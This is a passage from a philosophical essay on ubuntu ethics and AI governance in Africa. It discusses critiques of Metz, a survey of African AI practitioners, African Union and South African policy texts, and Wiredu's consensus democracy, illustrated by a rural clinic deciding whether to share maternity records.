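Andanda, a legal scholar in Johannesburg, and Düwell, a philosopher in Darmstadt, are less hostile to theory. In *Individualistic Versus Relational Ethics* (2024), they praise Metz's systematic ambition and think a globalized world needs universal ethics, but they object to his contrast between a relational Africa and an individualist West. They argue that, while Kant left a body of texts, contemporary intellectuals have reconstructed ubuntu from mainly unwritten sources, partly with concepts from Western debates. One of these is the opposition between liberals and communitarians, which arose in the United States in the twentieth century and may not even fit Europe. This objection applies to Etieyibo at least as much as to Metz, because Etieyibo's charge of imperialism depends on that opposition.

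Some reconstruction is unavoidable. Metz, in *Humility and the African Philosophy of Ubuntu*, notes that African philosophy is long-standing but only in its third generation of literate contributors, so a critic who describes the practice as it was before the theorists arrived is also reconstructing it.

Andanda and Düwell would begin with what human beings share. People everywhere are vulnerable, depend on each other and have to make sense of their lives, so many traditions unsurprisingly arrived at something like the Golden Rule. Metz describes their approach as aiming more at a well-grounded decision in a practical context than at a general theory. This is attractive in a hospital, where a Zulu nurse, a Kantian doctor and a Catholic family may all agree to stop a treatment without agreeing on what dignity is.

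Metz is happy for them to pursue their project alongside his, but he objects to their talk of "the" aim of comparing traditions. He also argues that common ground runs out in hard cases, and repeats that the Golden Rule is indeterminate when somebody must bear a burden. He is right about the rule, but this is a weaker reply to the claim about context, since the people around the hospital bed don't have to derive a decision from the rule. They can use it to understand what each person stands to lose, and then discuss who should bear the loss. Metz would have to show that his own principle does better in the same cases, and he leaves some of these to judgement too, as with the predator that keeps an ecosystem stable.

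### The claim that ubuntu has run its course

In *The end of ubuntu*, Matolino and Kwindingwi (2013) reject the assumption, made by those who defend ubuntu as a practice, that the practice still exists. They describe the promotion of ubuntu after apartheid as a project of the new black elite, who hoped to restore the dignity of the black masses and forge a shared identity. Even the government's slogan for public services, *Batho Pele* ("people first"), is a tribute to ubuntu. They say similar projects elsewhere in Africa failed publicly. They also argue that ubuntu needs "undifferentiated, small and tight-knit communities", which industrialization has largely destroyed.

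In his 2014 reply, Metz accepts much of the political criticism. He agrees that leaders often invoke ubuntu as part of a story about returning to an authentic African past, and that such stories tend to silence other ideas of how to be African. But the misuse of an ethic doesn't refute it, any more than social Darwinism refutes the theory of evolution. Philosophers can use any influence they have on politicians to criticize the misuse.

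Metz also denies that ubuntu needs a village. The tradition of welcoming strangers shows that it was never only for people who are close. In a modern version of *letsema*, a government could ask building firms to put up school libraries, families to donate books, and retired people to run them. City planners could arrange a dozen homes around a play area so that all the adults could watch the children. Metz admits that a bureaucrat who treats people as numbers shows little togetherness, but he thinks impartial procedures let a state care for far more people, and that this can justify the loss.

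These examples show that people in Johannesburg can share and care, but it is less clear that the examples continue the old practice. At a *letsema*, you work beside the people who will be in your field next week, while a woman who donates books may never meet anyone who reads them. The library looks like a successor to the harvest because Metz describes both in his theory's terms, as ways of sharing a life and caring for others. Someone who thinks the practice consisted in those particular ties will see the library as something new, though perhaps good. The case of the bureaucrat also requires a "decent balance" between identity and solidarity, and Metz gives no measure for it.

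Matolino continued the argument in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu* (2015), and others joined in. *Is it the end or just the beginning of ubuntu?* (2017) mainly supports Metz.

### A survey of Africans who work with AI

Most of these arguments rest on claims about how Africans live and think, but the philosophers rarely measure this. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, offer some evidence from a survey about trust. They sent an online questionnaire to people who had attended workshops on AI and trust in Namibia and Ghana in 2023, and to contacts in African companies and institutions. They analysed answers from 157 people who grew up across 25 African countries and had a professional or educational interest in AI. The questionnaire had 36 questions, mostly on five-point scales, and one open question about what trust means.

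Most respondents said that the community they grew up in guided their values. They overwhelmingly agreed that "we must always consider our families, neighbours and colleagues". They were split on whether every person has the right to do whatever they want, regardless of how the community might judge them. In South Africa 53% agreed, as did 55% in Namibia, while 83% in Zambia and 60% in Ethiopia disagreed. Some of these percentages may represent only a handful of people, since some countries in the comparison had only about five respondents.

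Many respondents defined trust using both terms from AI ethics, such as reliability and transparency, and words like goodwill, loyalty and respect. One called trust "a matter of amity and goodwill", and another described it as reciprocal and changing over time. Respondents often mentioned a person's intentions as well as competence when explaining why they trusted someone.

The answers about medicine are harder to interpret. Of the 111 respondents living in Africa, 76 trusted AI systems used by a local doctor or in a national hospital, compared with 16 of the 46 living elsewhere. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that a "local doctor" may be someone with whom the respondent has a long communal tie. That wouldn't explain the similar result for the national hospital. Their other suggestion, that Africans abroad are more aware of racial bias in medicine, fits both results.

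About 90% of the respondents had university degrees, nearly all wrote in English, and most had links to the two workshops, so they cannot represent the continent. Amugongo and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend studying, in practitioners' home languages, how they act on their values in everyday work. The questions also didn't make anyone choose between a neighbour and a stranger, or between harmony and somebody's freedom, and it is easy to agree that we must consider our families when doing so doesn't mean letting someone else down.

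Still, the answers count somewhat against Etieyibo's suggestion that ubuntu as practised puts the community first. About half of the South Africans in the sample endorsed a very strong statement of individual freedom, even though respondents in general thought that nobody makes it on their own. Those who endorsed it may have learned to value freedom from the West, as Etieyibo would probably say, but it is now among the values they live by. This mix of values is also awkward for Metz, who has argued that works by a single thinker are more likely than a questionnaire to reveal unity among a people's values. That is probably true, but some of the unity may come from the thinker.

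## Ubuntu as a basis for AI governance and policy

Writers on AI governance can avoid part of this dispute because they want ubuntu to shape the institutions that build, buy and regulate AI systems, and don't need it to judge every act. At a *lekgotla*, the expectation that everyone may speak affects who decides and which facts they hear, even though it doesn't settle what should happen to the boy who stole. Similarly, a country could use ubuntu to decide who sits on an ethics board or who shares the profits from local data.

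This position is more modest than Metz's, but critics can ask whether ubuntu makes any difference to it. International guidelines already call for fair, transparent AI that respects human rights. If a proposal based on ubuntu calls for the same things, the word adds little to the instructions. One way to check is to replace "ubuntu" with "human rights" or "fairness" and see whether anybody would have to act differently.

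### Mhlambi on rationality and personhood

In the abstract of his 2020 paper, which appears in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, Sabelo Mhlambi argues that the development of AI has depended on a traditional Western view of personhood as rationality. According to Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, he thinks this view excludes and discriminates against people who don't measure up to it. In the alternative view, which Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary*, someone is marked as a person by how she tries to emphasize her relations with other human beings.

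According to the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Mhlambi holds that when AI harms people, above all by making decisions about them automatically, the harm is at bottom a breach of personhood as ubuntu understands it, and of ubuntu's picture of a universe made up of relationships.

Suppose a bank's system refuses Thandi a loan to extend her hair salon. She might complain that the data were wrong, the system was biased, or nobody gave her a reason. A relational critic can add that the bank treated her as a set of figures and never dealt with her, and that the refusal also affects the two cousins she employs. These objections would still apply if the system were accurate and unbiased and the bank had given her a reason, so Mhlambi's diagnosis can identify a problem that a test for bias would miss.

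The remedy is less distinctive, because a human rights lawyer might also ask the bank to let Thandi put her case to an employee with the power to change the decision. The lawyer would mainly want the employee to check whether the bank treated Thandi lawfully, while the relational critic would also want him to consider her cousins and her history with the bank. That could help Thandi, but it could also put a newcomer with no local ties at a disadvantage.

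The idea that a system can breach someone's relational personhood also needs some interpretation. If personhood is a moral achievement that comes in degrees, a bank can't take it from Thandi by refusing her a loan. It would be more natural to say that the bank's managers are failing to become persons themselves because of how they relate to their customers, or that they are making it harder for Thandi to take part in the relationships through which people become persons. On the second reading, a regulator would have to ask what the loan would have allowed her to do with others.

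Mhlambi's historical claim is open to Andanda and Düwell's objection that contrasting a relational Africa with an individualist West is too simple. An engineer can also build a credit model without holding any view about personhood. Mhlambi could reply that the engineer has still inherited an assumption, since the model takes one applicant at a time and predicts what she will do. This weaker claim is more plausible and is enough to support his criticism of the bank.

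### Inclusion and the terms of participation

Gwagwa and colleagues focus on who benefits from AI. They argue that sub-Saharan Africa gained little from earlier industrial revolutions, even though foreign powers exploited its people and resources, and that AI could repeat this pattern. Manufacturers need Congolese cobalt for computer chips, and developers train algorithms on African data, but Africans are largely absent from decisions about how to use the technology.

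They also explain why better datasets would not solve the whole problem. Some people are in no database, and others are only partly represented because they are seldom online. Still others are in the databases but are too poor to interest companies and governments. More representative data would help someone whom facial recognition fails to recognize, but not a farmer whom a company has counted and decided to ignore.

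Gwagwa and colleagues don't propose to discard the existing principles of AI ethics. They cite a survey by Jobin and colleagues, who found that guidelines worldwide were converging on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. The same survey found substantial disagreement about what these principles mean and how to implement them. Gwagwa and colleagues think ubuntu can help here because it prescribes virtues, procedures and desired outcomes.

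The best example from Gwagwa and colleagues concerns justice. The European initiative AI4People interprets justice to include using AI to right past wrongs and sharing its benefits fairly. Gwagwa and colleagues reply that the wealth from AI still goes to a few developed countries, so the principle needs guidelines on how to include the people whose resources made the technology possible. They also want Africans to say explicitly how and on what terms they wish to take part.

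These are reasonable demands, but a defender of fairness could make all of them. Gwagwa and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves when they ask whether ubuntu should replace universal values or reinforce them, and they mostly answer that it should reinforce them. They also say that ubuntu resonates with the Golden Rule and that its relational approach is not unique to Africa. They chose ubuntu partly for the "practical and symbolic benefit" of relying on a value from the world's most economically disadvantaged region. This is a reason to let Africans help write the rules, even if their involvement doesn't change the rules.

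It is also unclear how ubuntu guides implementation when its procedures and outcomes conflict. Gwagwa and colleagues say that communitarianism can be a virtue, a procedure and an outcome. Suppose the members of a farming cooperative discuss an offer for their crop data and all agree to sell it for far less than it is worth. The procedure was communal, but the result is another case of Africans supplying a cheap resource. A regulator deciding whether to approve the sale would need to know whether to respect the members' agreement or protect their interests.

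### UNESCO and the privacy of groups

The differences between ubuntu and human rights are clearest in work on UNESCO. Before UNESCO drafted its guidelines on AI ethics, COMEST, its advisory commission on the ethics of science, proposed principles for them. Van Norren (2022), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*, objects that COMEST began with supposedly universal concepts of individual human rights, sustainability and good governance. These concepts may not be fully compatible with an ethic of relatedness that includes past and future generations.

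Van Norren concludes that ubuntu favours sharing over competition, so the benefits of AI should be distributed equitably even where this goes against capitalist logic. In this account, ubuntu also favours consensus over representative democracy and largely rejects transhumanism, the project of using technology to take humans beyond their present limits. It makes AI care for the elderly more controversial, because elders deserve the utmost respect and caring for them builds moral personhood. But AI may be welcome if it helps families and neighbours provide the care.

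Ubuntu emphasizes transparency within the group over individual privacy, but calls for stronger protection of the group's privacy. Suppose Ayanda tests positive for HIV, and a clinic's AI system stores the result. If she has a right to individual privacy, her uncle may not see the result without her permission. On Van Norren's account, her family seems to have some claim to know, though the clinic should guard the information closely against insurers and advertisers.

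Here, replacing "ubuntu" with "human rights" would change what the clinic has to do. Many readers will think the ubuntu requirement is worse, since Ayanda's uncle might throw her out of the house. Metz could agree, because on his account respecting Ayanda's capacity to commune includes leaving her free, which probably means letting her choose whom to tell. The difference therefore depends on an interpretation of ubuntu that other ubuntu theorists can reject.

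Van Norren's proposal about sharing also differs from a thin version of human rights, under which a company may keep whatever it earns lawfully, but it differs much less from ordinary arguments for redistribution. A regulator would still have to decide how large a share a company owes and to whom.

Van Norren also wants to supplement rules, which may hamper diversity, with bottom-up approaches such as "intercultural deep learning algorithms". These could let a system learn from practices that nobody has written down, but someone would still have to choose whose practices it learns from. Van Norren warns that consulting Africans doesn't automatically mean consulting African philosophers or sages, since many Africans have had a Westernized education.

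### Ubuntu at the negotiating table

*Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* (Primus, 2026) applies ubuntu to the contracts through which African countries obtain AI. Primus starts from a United Nations Development Programme report, *The Next Great Divergence*, which warns that AI will probably widen inequality between and within countries unless governments choose otherwise. Because most AI systems used in Africa come from elsewhere, Primus regards partnerships with foreign firms as unavoidable and asks how countries can use them to build their own skills and institutions.

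Primus proposed two tools, both forthcoming as of February 2026. The Ubuntu AI Framework treats AI systems as arrangements that shape relationships between states, firms, institutions and communities. The Ubuntu AI Scorecard assesses partnerships and purchases on ownership, skills, data sovereignty, governance, and social and economic impact. Both grew out of a gathering of researchers, artists, technologists and civil society groups.

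Suppose a health ministry has two offers for a system that reads chest X-rays. One firm offers a slightly more accurate system at a lower price, but it keeps the data abroad and nobody outside the firm can inspect the software. The other would train local engineers and store the scans in the country. The ministry would choose the first firm on price and accuracy alone, but the scorecard gives it reasons to prefer the second.

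The scorecard could therefore change what the ministry buys. However, an economist who wanted to build up local industry would ask the same questions about skills and ownership without mentioning ubuntu. The ministry would also need to know how many missed cases of tuberculosis it should accept in return for local expertise. It has to weight the criteria before it can rank the offers, and the ideal of becoming a person through other persons doesn't supply the weights.

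Ubuntu might matter more if the scorecard covered relationships within the country as thoroughly as those with foreign vendors. A ministry could negotiate excellent terms and then install the system without consulting any nurses or patients. Primus includes communities among those whose relationships matter, so the framework provides grounds for objecting to this that a policy concerned only with national sovereignty would not.

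### Official texts

The African Union's strategy is the broadest official AI policy to name ubuntu. The union's Executive Council of foreign ministers adopted it in July 2024, and the OECD.AI Policy Navigator's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) lists its implementation period as 2025 to 2030. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, the strategy calls on member states to develop national strategies and governance frameworks that suit local contexts. It therefore leaves much of the detailed rule-making to them.

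Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, quotes the strategy's call for guidelines on AI ethics that respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality". Yilma argues that "respect" suggests restraint, so the strategy may only call for developers to avoid damaging African values, not to build on them. This reading is possible but not compelling, because Metz also asks people to respect the capacity to commune, and he derives positive duties from it.

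The rest of the phrase, "collective community over individuality", is a bigger problem. It is close to the interpretation of ubuntu that Metz argued against at length in 2011. It also fits poorly with the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), whose guiding principles include human rights and human dignity. If a ministry wants medical records from a whole district to train a model and one woman refuses, the phrase supports the ministry, while the commitment to human rights supports her. By contrast, *Ubuntu in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* treats each individual's intrinsic value as part of ubuntu, so she would also have a claim under ubuntu.

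South Africa went furthest towards putting ubuntu into a national policy. On 10 April 2026 the government published the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for public comment. Under the heading "Ubuntu as a beacon and a lens", the draft describes ubuntu as a philosophy of interdependence, community and shared responsibility that guides AI policy to respect human dignity, fairness and social equity. It says AI should therefore benefit society at large, respect diversity and serve the common good.

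This passage is in the part of the draft on cultural preservation and international integration. Ubuntu is not among the draft's six key principles, which are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft has long published the same six principles for its own AI systems. The passage explains ubuntu mainly in terms of dignity, fairness, transparency and accountability, so replacing the word "ubuntu" would change almost nothing.

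Some of the institutions in the draft would suit ubuntu rather well. An ombudsperson would hear challenges to AI decisions. An insurance fund would compensate victims when liability was hard to establish, so that someone injured by a system would not bear the loss alone. But the draft models this fund on South Africa's Road Accident Fund, which compensates people injured in traffic, rather than deriving it from ubuntu, and a government unfamiliar with ubuntu could have proposed the same fund.

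Communications minister Solly Malatsi announced the draft's withdrawal after an internal inquiry confirmed that its reference list contained fictitious sources, as SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* reports. The formal notice, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), appeared on 12 June and withdrew the whole draft. According to ITWeb, the department still hoped to finish a policy in the 2026/27 financial year. The draft's language about a beacon and a lens is therefore not binding, and the next draft may omit it.

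Yilma examined national strategies from Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, along with several continental texts. His sample omits many countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, so it can't show how common ubuntu is in African AI policy. The table shows where ubuntu appears in four of the sub-Saharan texts that Yilma discusses, in the African Union's strategy, and in South Africa's draft. The OECD, mentioned in the entry on Ghana, is an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Yilma treats its AI principles as typically Western.

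| Text and status | Where ubuntu appears | What the text says it requires | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, Resolution 473 (2021); non-binding | In the preamble, among African values, norms and ethics | A footnote describes it as the shared humanity that connects people | States should seriously consider African values when they make rules for AI |
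| African Union, continental strategy; adopted July 2024 | In the opening pages, among the areas for action | Respect for "collective community over individuality" | Whoever writes the planned ethics guidelines |
| South Africa, draft policy; published April 2026, withdrawn June 2026 | In a policy intervention on cultural values, but not among the six key principles | Dignity, fairness, social equity and benefits for society at large | The passage on ubuntu names nobody |
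| Ghana, national strategy of 2022 | Nowhere | Nothing | Nobody under ubuntu; the strategy plans to give developers guidance, including from the OECD and UNESCO |
| Rwanda, national policy of 2023; adopted | Nowhere | Nothing | Nobody under ubuntu; the government promises practical ethical guidelines |
| Benin, national strategy of 2023 | Not by name, though Yilma sees an indirect reference | Solidarity, peace and concern for people and the planet, among other things | Lawmakers should require monitoring that takes these concepts into account |

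DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (May 2026) lists Rwanda among the few African countries with an adopted national AI policy. Such policies set out a government's priorities, so even one that named ubuntu prominently might impose no legal duty on a developer.

Yilma concludes that Benin's strategy is the only national or continental text that references or implies ubuntu, but the African Union's strategy names ubuntu in a passage he quotes. Benin's list of concepts is also weak evidence for his claim, though its drafters may have been thinking of ubuntu. "People, planet, prosperity, peace" are four of the five headings of the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. Most of the other concepts on the list, such as transparency, non-maleficence and privacy, match the global principles that Jobin and colleagues found.

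UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation is a better example of indirect influence. It doesn't mention ubuntu, but it includes a passage on living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who helped draft the Recommendation, says the drafters added the passage to incorporate ubuntu and Eastern philosophies such as Buddhism and Taoism. Six of the 24 experts who wrote the text came from Africa. Their participation changed the document, though in a way that supporters of several philosophies could accept.

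### Whether ubuntu needs to be distinctive

Yilma thinks these texts say so little because ubuntu has no clear normative content and may not represent Africa. He notes that the African Commission lists a "communitarian ethos" separately from ubuntu, although ubuntu is itself communitarian, and that freedom from discrimination is a universal principle. He also doubts that a developer could translate "a person is a person through other persons" into a fairness measure or any other element of a design.

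Yilma's worry about vagueness is reasonable when applied to the official texts. But he defines an African ethical perspective as one whose values are unique to communities in Africa, which is too strict. European ethics would fail the same test, since people elsewhere also value honesty and freedom. Metz's test, whether the ideas have long been salient in the region, makes more sense. Yilma also cites ubuntu's absence from South Africa's final constitution as evidence that it lacks influence there, but the country's judges continued to use ubuntu after 1996.

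Defenders of ubuntu can also argue that it can matter even when it doesn't change the recommendation. Suppose a city council decides where to put a well without asking the people who will use it, and happens to choose the spot they would have chosen. The residents could still fairly complain that nobody asked them. Many critics of AI ethics think Africans have a similar complaint about guidelines written elsewhere. Yilma relates this to what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which people give a speaker less credibility because of who she is.

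This is a strong argument for including Africans in the institutions that govern AI, but a weaker one for ubuntu in particular, because the Africans who take part may prefer other principles. Egypt's AI charter, for example, presents the country's interpretation of international guidelines and highlights its adherence to the OECD's principles. Insisting that Egyptian delegates advocate ubuntu would repeat the mistake of deciding for them what they think.

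Agreement between ubuntu and human rights can also be useful. A rule against secret automated decisions may win more support in a South African town if a local leader can explain it through ubuntu as well as through the constitution. The two justifications may also lead people to notice different cases, as the relational complaint about Thandi's loan shows. But if both lead to the same rule, their agreement is no evidence that ubuntu could guide a regulator on questions the constitution doesn't address.

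The best example defenders give of ubuntu making a practical difference is data governance. In the usual model, each person controls her own information and may consent to its use. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) explains that relational frameworks challenge this model because data about one person also affect others. On this view, individuals can't fully exercise data rights on their own.

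Suppose a phone company asks the 400 people in a village for permission to sell their location records, and 300 agree. An insurer learns from the records that many villagers visit a tuberculosis clinic, and it raises the premiums of all 400. The 100 who refused are harmed as much as their neighbours, because withholding individual consent could not protect them. If the village had held a collective right over the data, its members could have discussed the sale beforehand and set conditions on it.

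A fairness rule could forbid the insurer to raise the premiums, but it wouldn't give the villagers a say before the company collected anything. Collective control would therefore require a different institution and a different justification. Ubuntu is only one possible basis for that control. The University of Cape Town refers to relational frameworks "like but not limited to Ubuntu", and the African Charter's rights of peoples could also support it.

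A collective right also needs someone to exercise it. The villagers might decide by consensus or by vote, but a chief might also sell the records over their objections, or the state might claim to act for the whole nation. South Africa's withdrawn draft came close to making that last claim. It promised strict enforcement of the data protection law, but it also required local personal data to be treated "as a public good", partly because the data provide market intelligence. Anyone who uses ubuntu to defend communal data has to explain why the villagers should control their records rather than a ministry that wants to help startups.

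## Making decisions about AI by consensus

Villagers who hold a collective right over their records still need a way to decide what to do with them. Kwasi Wiredu, the Ghanaian defender of sympathetic impartiality, wanted African countries to make public decisions by consensus instead of by majority vote. He drew on the traditional politics of his own people, the Ashanti, rather than on ubuntu, but supporters of ubuntu also value consensus. Metz considers it pro tanto wrong to settle a political conflict despite continued dissent when one could seek consensus. His theory can explain why, since outvoting people divides a "we" into winners and losers.

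If overriding dissent is only pro tanto wrong, saving lives can outweigh that wrong, so a council with one hour to decide whether to evacuate a flooded street may take a vote. Wright's summary of Metz's talk is stricter because it makes consensus necessary for a just way forward. On that version, the council could not act justly until every dissenter agreed.

### Agreement on what to do

Wiredu's *Democracy by Consensus* distinguishes agreement on what is the case, on what ought to be the case, and on what is to be done. The first two depend largely on how many people agree. For example, scientists have a consensus that the universe began with a big bang if most cosmologists in most places believe it, even if a few don't. Consensus on what is to be done, which Wiredu calls decisional consensus, requires everyone concerned to accept the decision.

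People first discuss the matter, which may resolve their differences. If it doesn't, Wiredu thinks they have four options: stay deadlocked, do what a minority wants, do what the majority wants, or compromise. To compromise, they cut parts from each proposal until everyone can live with what remains. The result may be "not believed by any to be objectively what ought to be done", but they all accept it as the thing to do in the circumstances.

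People can reach consensus on an action for the sake of peace, but they can't choose their beliefs for that reason. A councillor who doubts that a bridge is safe can't simply decide to believe that it is. But she and a colleague who is sure it will hold can both agree to close it to lorries until an engineer has inspected it.

Wiredu argues against majority rule on the principle that people normally have a moral right not to have their interests affected without their consent. A majority can ignore this right year after year. He recalls that Ghana's dominant party after colonial rule had the slogan "We are many and they are few". Requiring a two-thirds majority helps only a little, since two-thirds of a parliament can still oppress the other third. Under consensus, the majority might sometimes defer to the minority, and the same people need not be in the minority every time. To prevent permanent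 blocs, Wiredu would have individuals stand for election instead of parties and give some seats to bodies such as trade unions and farmers' councils.

Consensus is not a determinate principle, because two councils could face the same facts and reach different compromises, and Wiredu would accept either. This is an advantage when people hold rival principles, since they need not agree on their reasons. But people can't decide by consensus when they can't agree or can't meet, so they need another rule for those cases.

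### Whether consensus depends on shared beliefs

In *Demokratie oder Konsensus?* (1998), the German version of a reply to Wiredu, Emmanuel Chukwudi Eze doubts that the Ashanti reached consensus by reasoning alone. They regarded their king as a link between the living and the ancestors. Wiredu says the king's legitimate influence came from the persuasiveness of his ideas, but Eze asks why we should suppose that the king's subjects saw it that way. Perhaps they were willing to reason together because they already believed in a common past and future, which they learned from myths about their origins. If so, a largely secular country with several religions can't simply adopt the practice. It would need new myths to make people equally willing to cooperate.

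Matolino (2009), in *A Response to Eze's critique of Wiredu's consensual democracy*, defended Wiredu, arguing that consensual democracy has more appeal than Eze concedes. In *Rationality and Consensus in Kwasi Wiredu's Traditional African Polities* (2016), he wrote that consensus could work in a modern society without traditional supports if Wiredu is right, but that if Eze is right, it can't work in a largely urban Africa where those supports have mostly disappeared. Matolino also argued with Kwindingwi that ubuntu needs small, tight-knit communities. He can hold both views if consensus rests on reasoning, but then a city could practise consensus without ubuntu.

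Parker English, in a 2022 review of Barry Hallen's *Reading Wiredu*, combines the two accounts by suggesting that people debated freely before a decision and that the chief's sacred authority gave it force afterwards. This seems plausible, and it divides Eze's problem into two parts. A modern community can replace the chief's authority with a contract that courts enforce, but a contract doesn't make anyone willing to compromise. Wiredu admits that this willingness came from a general culture of consensus that Africans now need to relearn.

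In *The Challenge of Working with Believable Instead of Historically Verifiable Claims* (2021), Emmanuel Ani doubts that anyone knows what the Ashanti did. Wiredu took his facts from a book by Kofi Busia, and Ani reports that Busia never uses the word "consensus". Wiredu also claims that the Ashanti had no old word for voting, yet he says they deliberately rejected majority decisions, which means they must have known of the idea. Matolino thinks philosophers can work out which account is closer to reality without historical proof. Ani answers that a believable account can be false. Matolino had written that a chief was largely silent during deliberations, but council minutes show the Ashanti king proposing topics, listening, and summing up based on his own views as well as other people's. The minutes date from the 1940s, under British rule, so they too are weak evidence about earlier centuries.

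Mistaken beliefs about history can lead to bad institutions. Ani's example is Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, who believed that precolonial Africans owned nothing privately and whose government eventually forced people to comply with a policy based on that belief. However, a procedure can be worth adopting even if nobody's ancestors used it. Wiredu points to Switzerland and Belgium as modern countries that come close to governing by consensus. Ani has argued that a diverse society needs deliberation more than a homogeneous one does, because people have little to deliberate about unless they differ. That is a good reason to want consensus in a divided country, but it doesn't show that people there can reach it.

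### How agreement can hide pressure

Wiredu argues that the interests of all members of a society are ultimately the same, even if they don't see this at the time. He illustrates this with an Ashanti image of a crocodile with two heads and one stomach. The heads fight over food, although it will all reach the same stomach. Eze replies that each head may enjoy chewing the food. He also asks what interests an oil company that wants to pump oil out of Nigeria as fast as possible shares with the Ogoni, who are trying to survive where the oil is. People who profit from an arrangement have a strong incentive to tell the others that everyone's interests are the same.

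In *Democracy by Consensus*, which he wrote after Eze's reply, Wiredu relies less on this claim. He expects important differences to remain after discussion and asks only for compromise and some commitment to the general good. He also says that a slave and a hardened slave master can't reach a consensus about human autonomy, and that an exploiter's interests have no moral weight against those of the people he exploits. The second point would help the Ogoni if everybody agreed that the company was exploiting them, but the company would deny it.

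Pressure can also come from inside the group. Ani's *On traditional African consensual rationality* (2014) describes how people who seek consensus may give in to dominant individuals, to the majority view, or to the group's wish to stay united. The decision then includes more people but is no better informed. Ani proposes building more open contest into the discussion, so that it is neither too consensual nor purely adversarial.

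A council can also reach unanimity by leaving people out. Wiredu notes that Athenian democracy disenfranchised women and slaves. Kwesi (2021), in *People and power in an African consensual democracy*, asks who "the people" were in the traditional African systems that philosophers call democratic. If only senior men may speak, their agreement does not show what their wives and daughters would accept. Such a council violates Wiredu's own principle, because its decisions affect women's interests without their consent.

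### A clinic's maternity records

The following case illustrates how his proposal could work. A company asks a rural clinic for ten years of maternity records to train a model that would warn nurses when a pregnancy is becoming dangerous. The clinic serves several long-settled villages and a smaller number of migrant farm workers.

The community first has to decide who sits at the meeting. The chief and the elders could probably agree quickly, but few of them have a maternity record. The women whose records the company wants are the most affected, and the nurses will have to act on the warnings. The farm workers need seats because they would lose any general election. Wiredu's idea of giving seats to associations would work here. A mothers' group, a farm workers' union and a church could each send somebody, alongside a representative from each village, so a woman who works on a farm would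 have more than one person to speak for her. The company should answer questions, but it doesn't need a seat because it can protect itself by withdrawing.

The meeting then has to separate the three kinds of question. One kind is questions of fact, such as whether a stranger could identify a woman from her record after the clinic removes her name. If a nurse says yes and the company says no, agreeing on "perhaps" doesn't answer the question. An independent engineer should test whether the woman can be identified and explain the result in the languages people speak at home.

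Whether a woman's family has some claim to her medical history is a moral question. Some of the elders may agree with Van Norren's *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu* (2020) that openness within the group extends to medicine, but many of the mothers will not. Both sides can leave the question open if they agree on terms for the records.

Suppose the company wants to use every record for any purpose, and the mothers' group wants to release none. After cutting some proposals, the participants arrive at a draft. Under this draft, the company may use the last five years of records for this one model, and the records stay on a computer at the clinic. The clinic gets the model free, and no relative or insurer sees anything.

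Each representative takes the draft home, discusses it, and returns to say whether her group accepts it. Silence shouldn't count as acceptance. A mother who thinks the terms are too generous can still consent if she can live with them. But if she says yes only because the chief employs her son, she has conformed rather than consented. Collecting objections privately before anyone powerful speaks and asking an outsider to sum up could reduce this danger.

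The clinic also needs each woman's consent, because Wiredu's principle gives the right of consent to individuals. The group's agreement should therefore only allow the clinic to ask each patient for her record, and she may refuse. The collective terms are still necessary because her refusal alone may not protect her, as with the villagers' location records.

### When one group refuses

The farm workers refuse. Some have no residence papers, and they fear the police will get the records. The others offer to delete nationalities and addresses. If this isn't enough, the clinic could leave out the farm workers' records, but the model might then be less accurate for pregnant farm workers, who may need its warnings most.

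If the farm workers oppose the whole project even on these terms, the community has to know whether their refusal stops it. English objects that consensus gives every minority a veto. He compares it to the early United States, where payments toward national revenue were voluntary and many states stopped paying their share after the war. Wiredu hopes that people who don't expect to get their way every time will give way to each other. The farm workers might have more reason to do so if the villages gave way to them last year over the clinic's opening hours than if they have lost every dispute so far.

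Ani (2021) argues in *What Exactly is Voting to Consensual Deliberation?* that implicit voting has always been a last resort when people fail to reach unanimity. The community could make each group's refusal final for its own records, while a second meeting may settle everything else by a two-thirds vote. A majority could then never take the farm workers' records, but it could still introduce a model they distrust.

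The community should agree on this rule before anyone knows which group will refuse. This is close to Eze's view that the only consensus a democracy needs is an initial agreement on rules that protect dissent as well as agreement.

The meeting also needs a default that applies until it decides. The clinic should probably keep the records to itself, because it can release them later but would struggle to get back copies that a company had already used. But this default favours the opponents, who get what they want for as long as the discussion lasts, and nurses may miss dangerous pregnancies that the model would have detected. If the clinic had already handed over the records, a default of carrying on as before would give the company the same advantage. A deadline for the second meeting would limit the power of whichever side gains from delay. If a trial had already shown that the model saved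 many lives and exposed nobody's records, the case for waiting would be much weaker.

### Rules made in advance and choices made in seconds

The community can use the same procedure to decide how cautious the model should be. A very cautious model will send many women on long, unnecessary journeys to hospital, and a less cautious one will miss more emergencies. Engineers can estimate how many unnecessary journeys and missed emergencies to expect at each setting. The representatives can then bargain over the setting, because there are many options between the extremes.

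Other rules are harder to divide. The elders may want the system to alert a husband when his wife is in danger, while the mothers' group wants it to alert only her and the nurse. They could agree to tell husbands only in an emergency, but they would then already be accepting that a husband has some claim to know. Ani argued in *On agreed actions without agreed notions* (2014) that some issues are so value-laden that no group decision about them can be neutral. He thinks it is sometimes better to argue openly about values than to let the differences become hidden and dangerous, provided people can find some common ground. These people have some, since they all want the mothers to survive.

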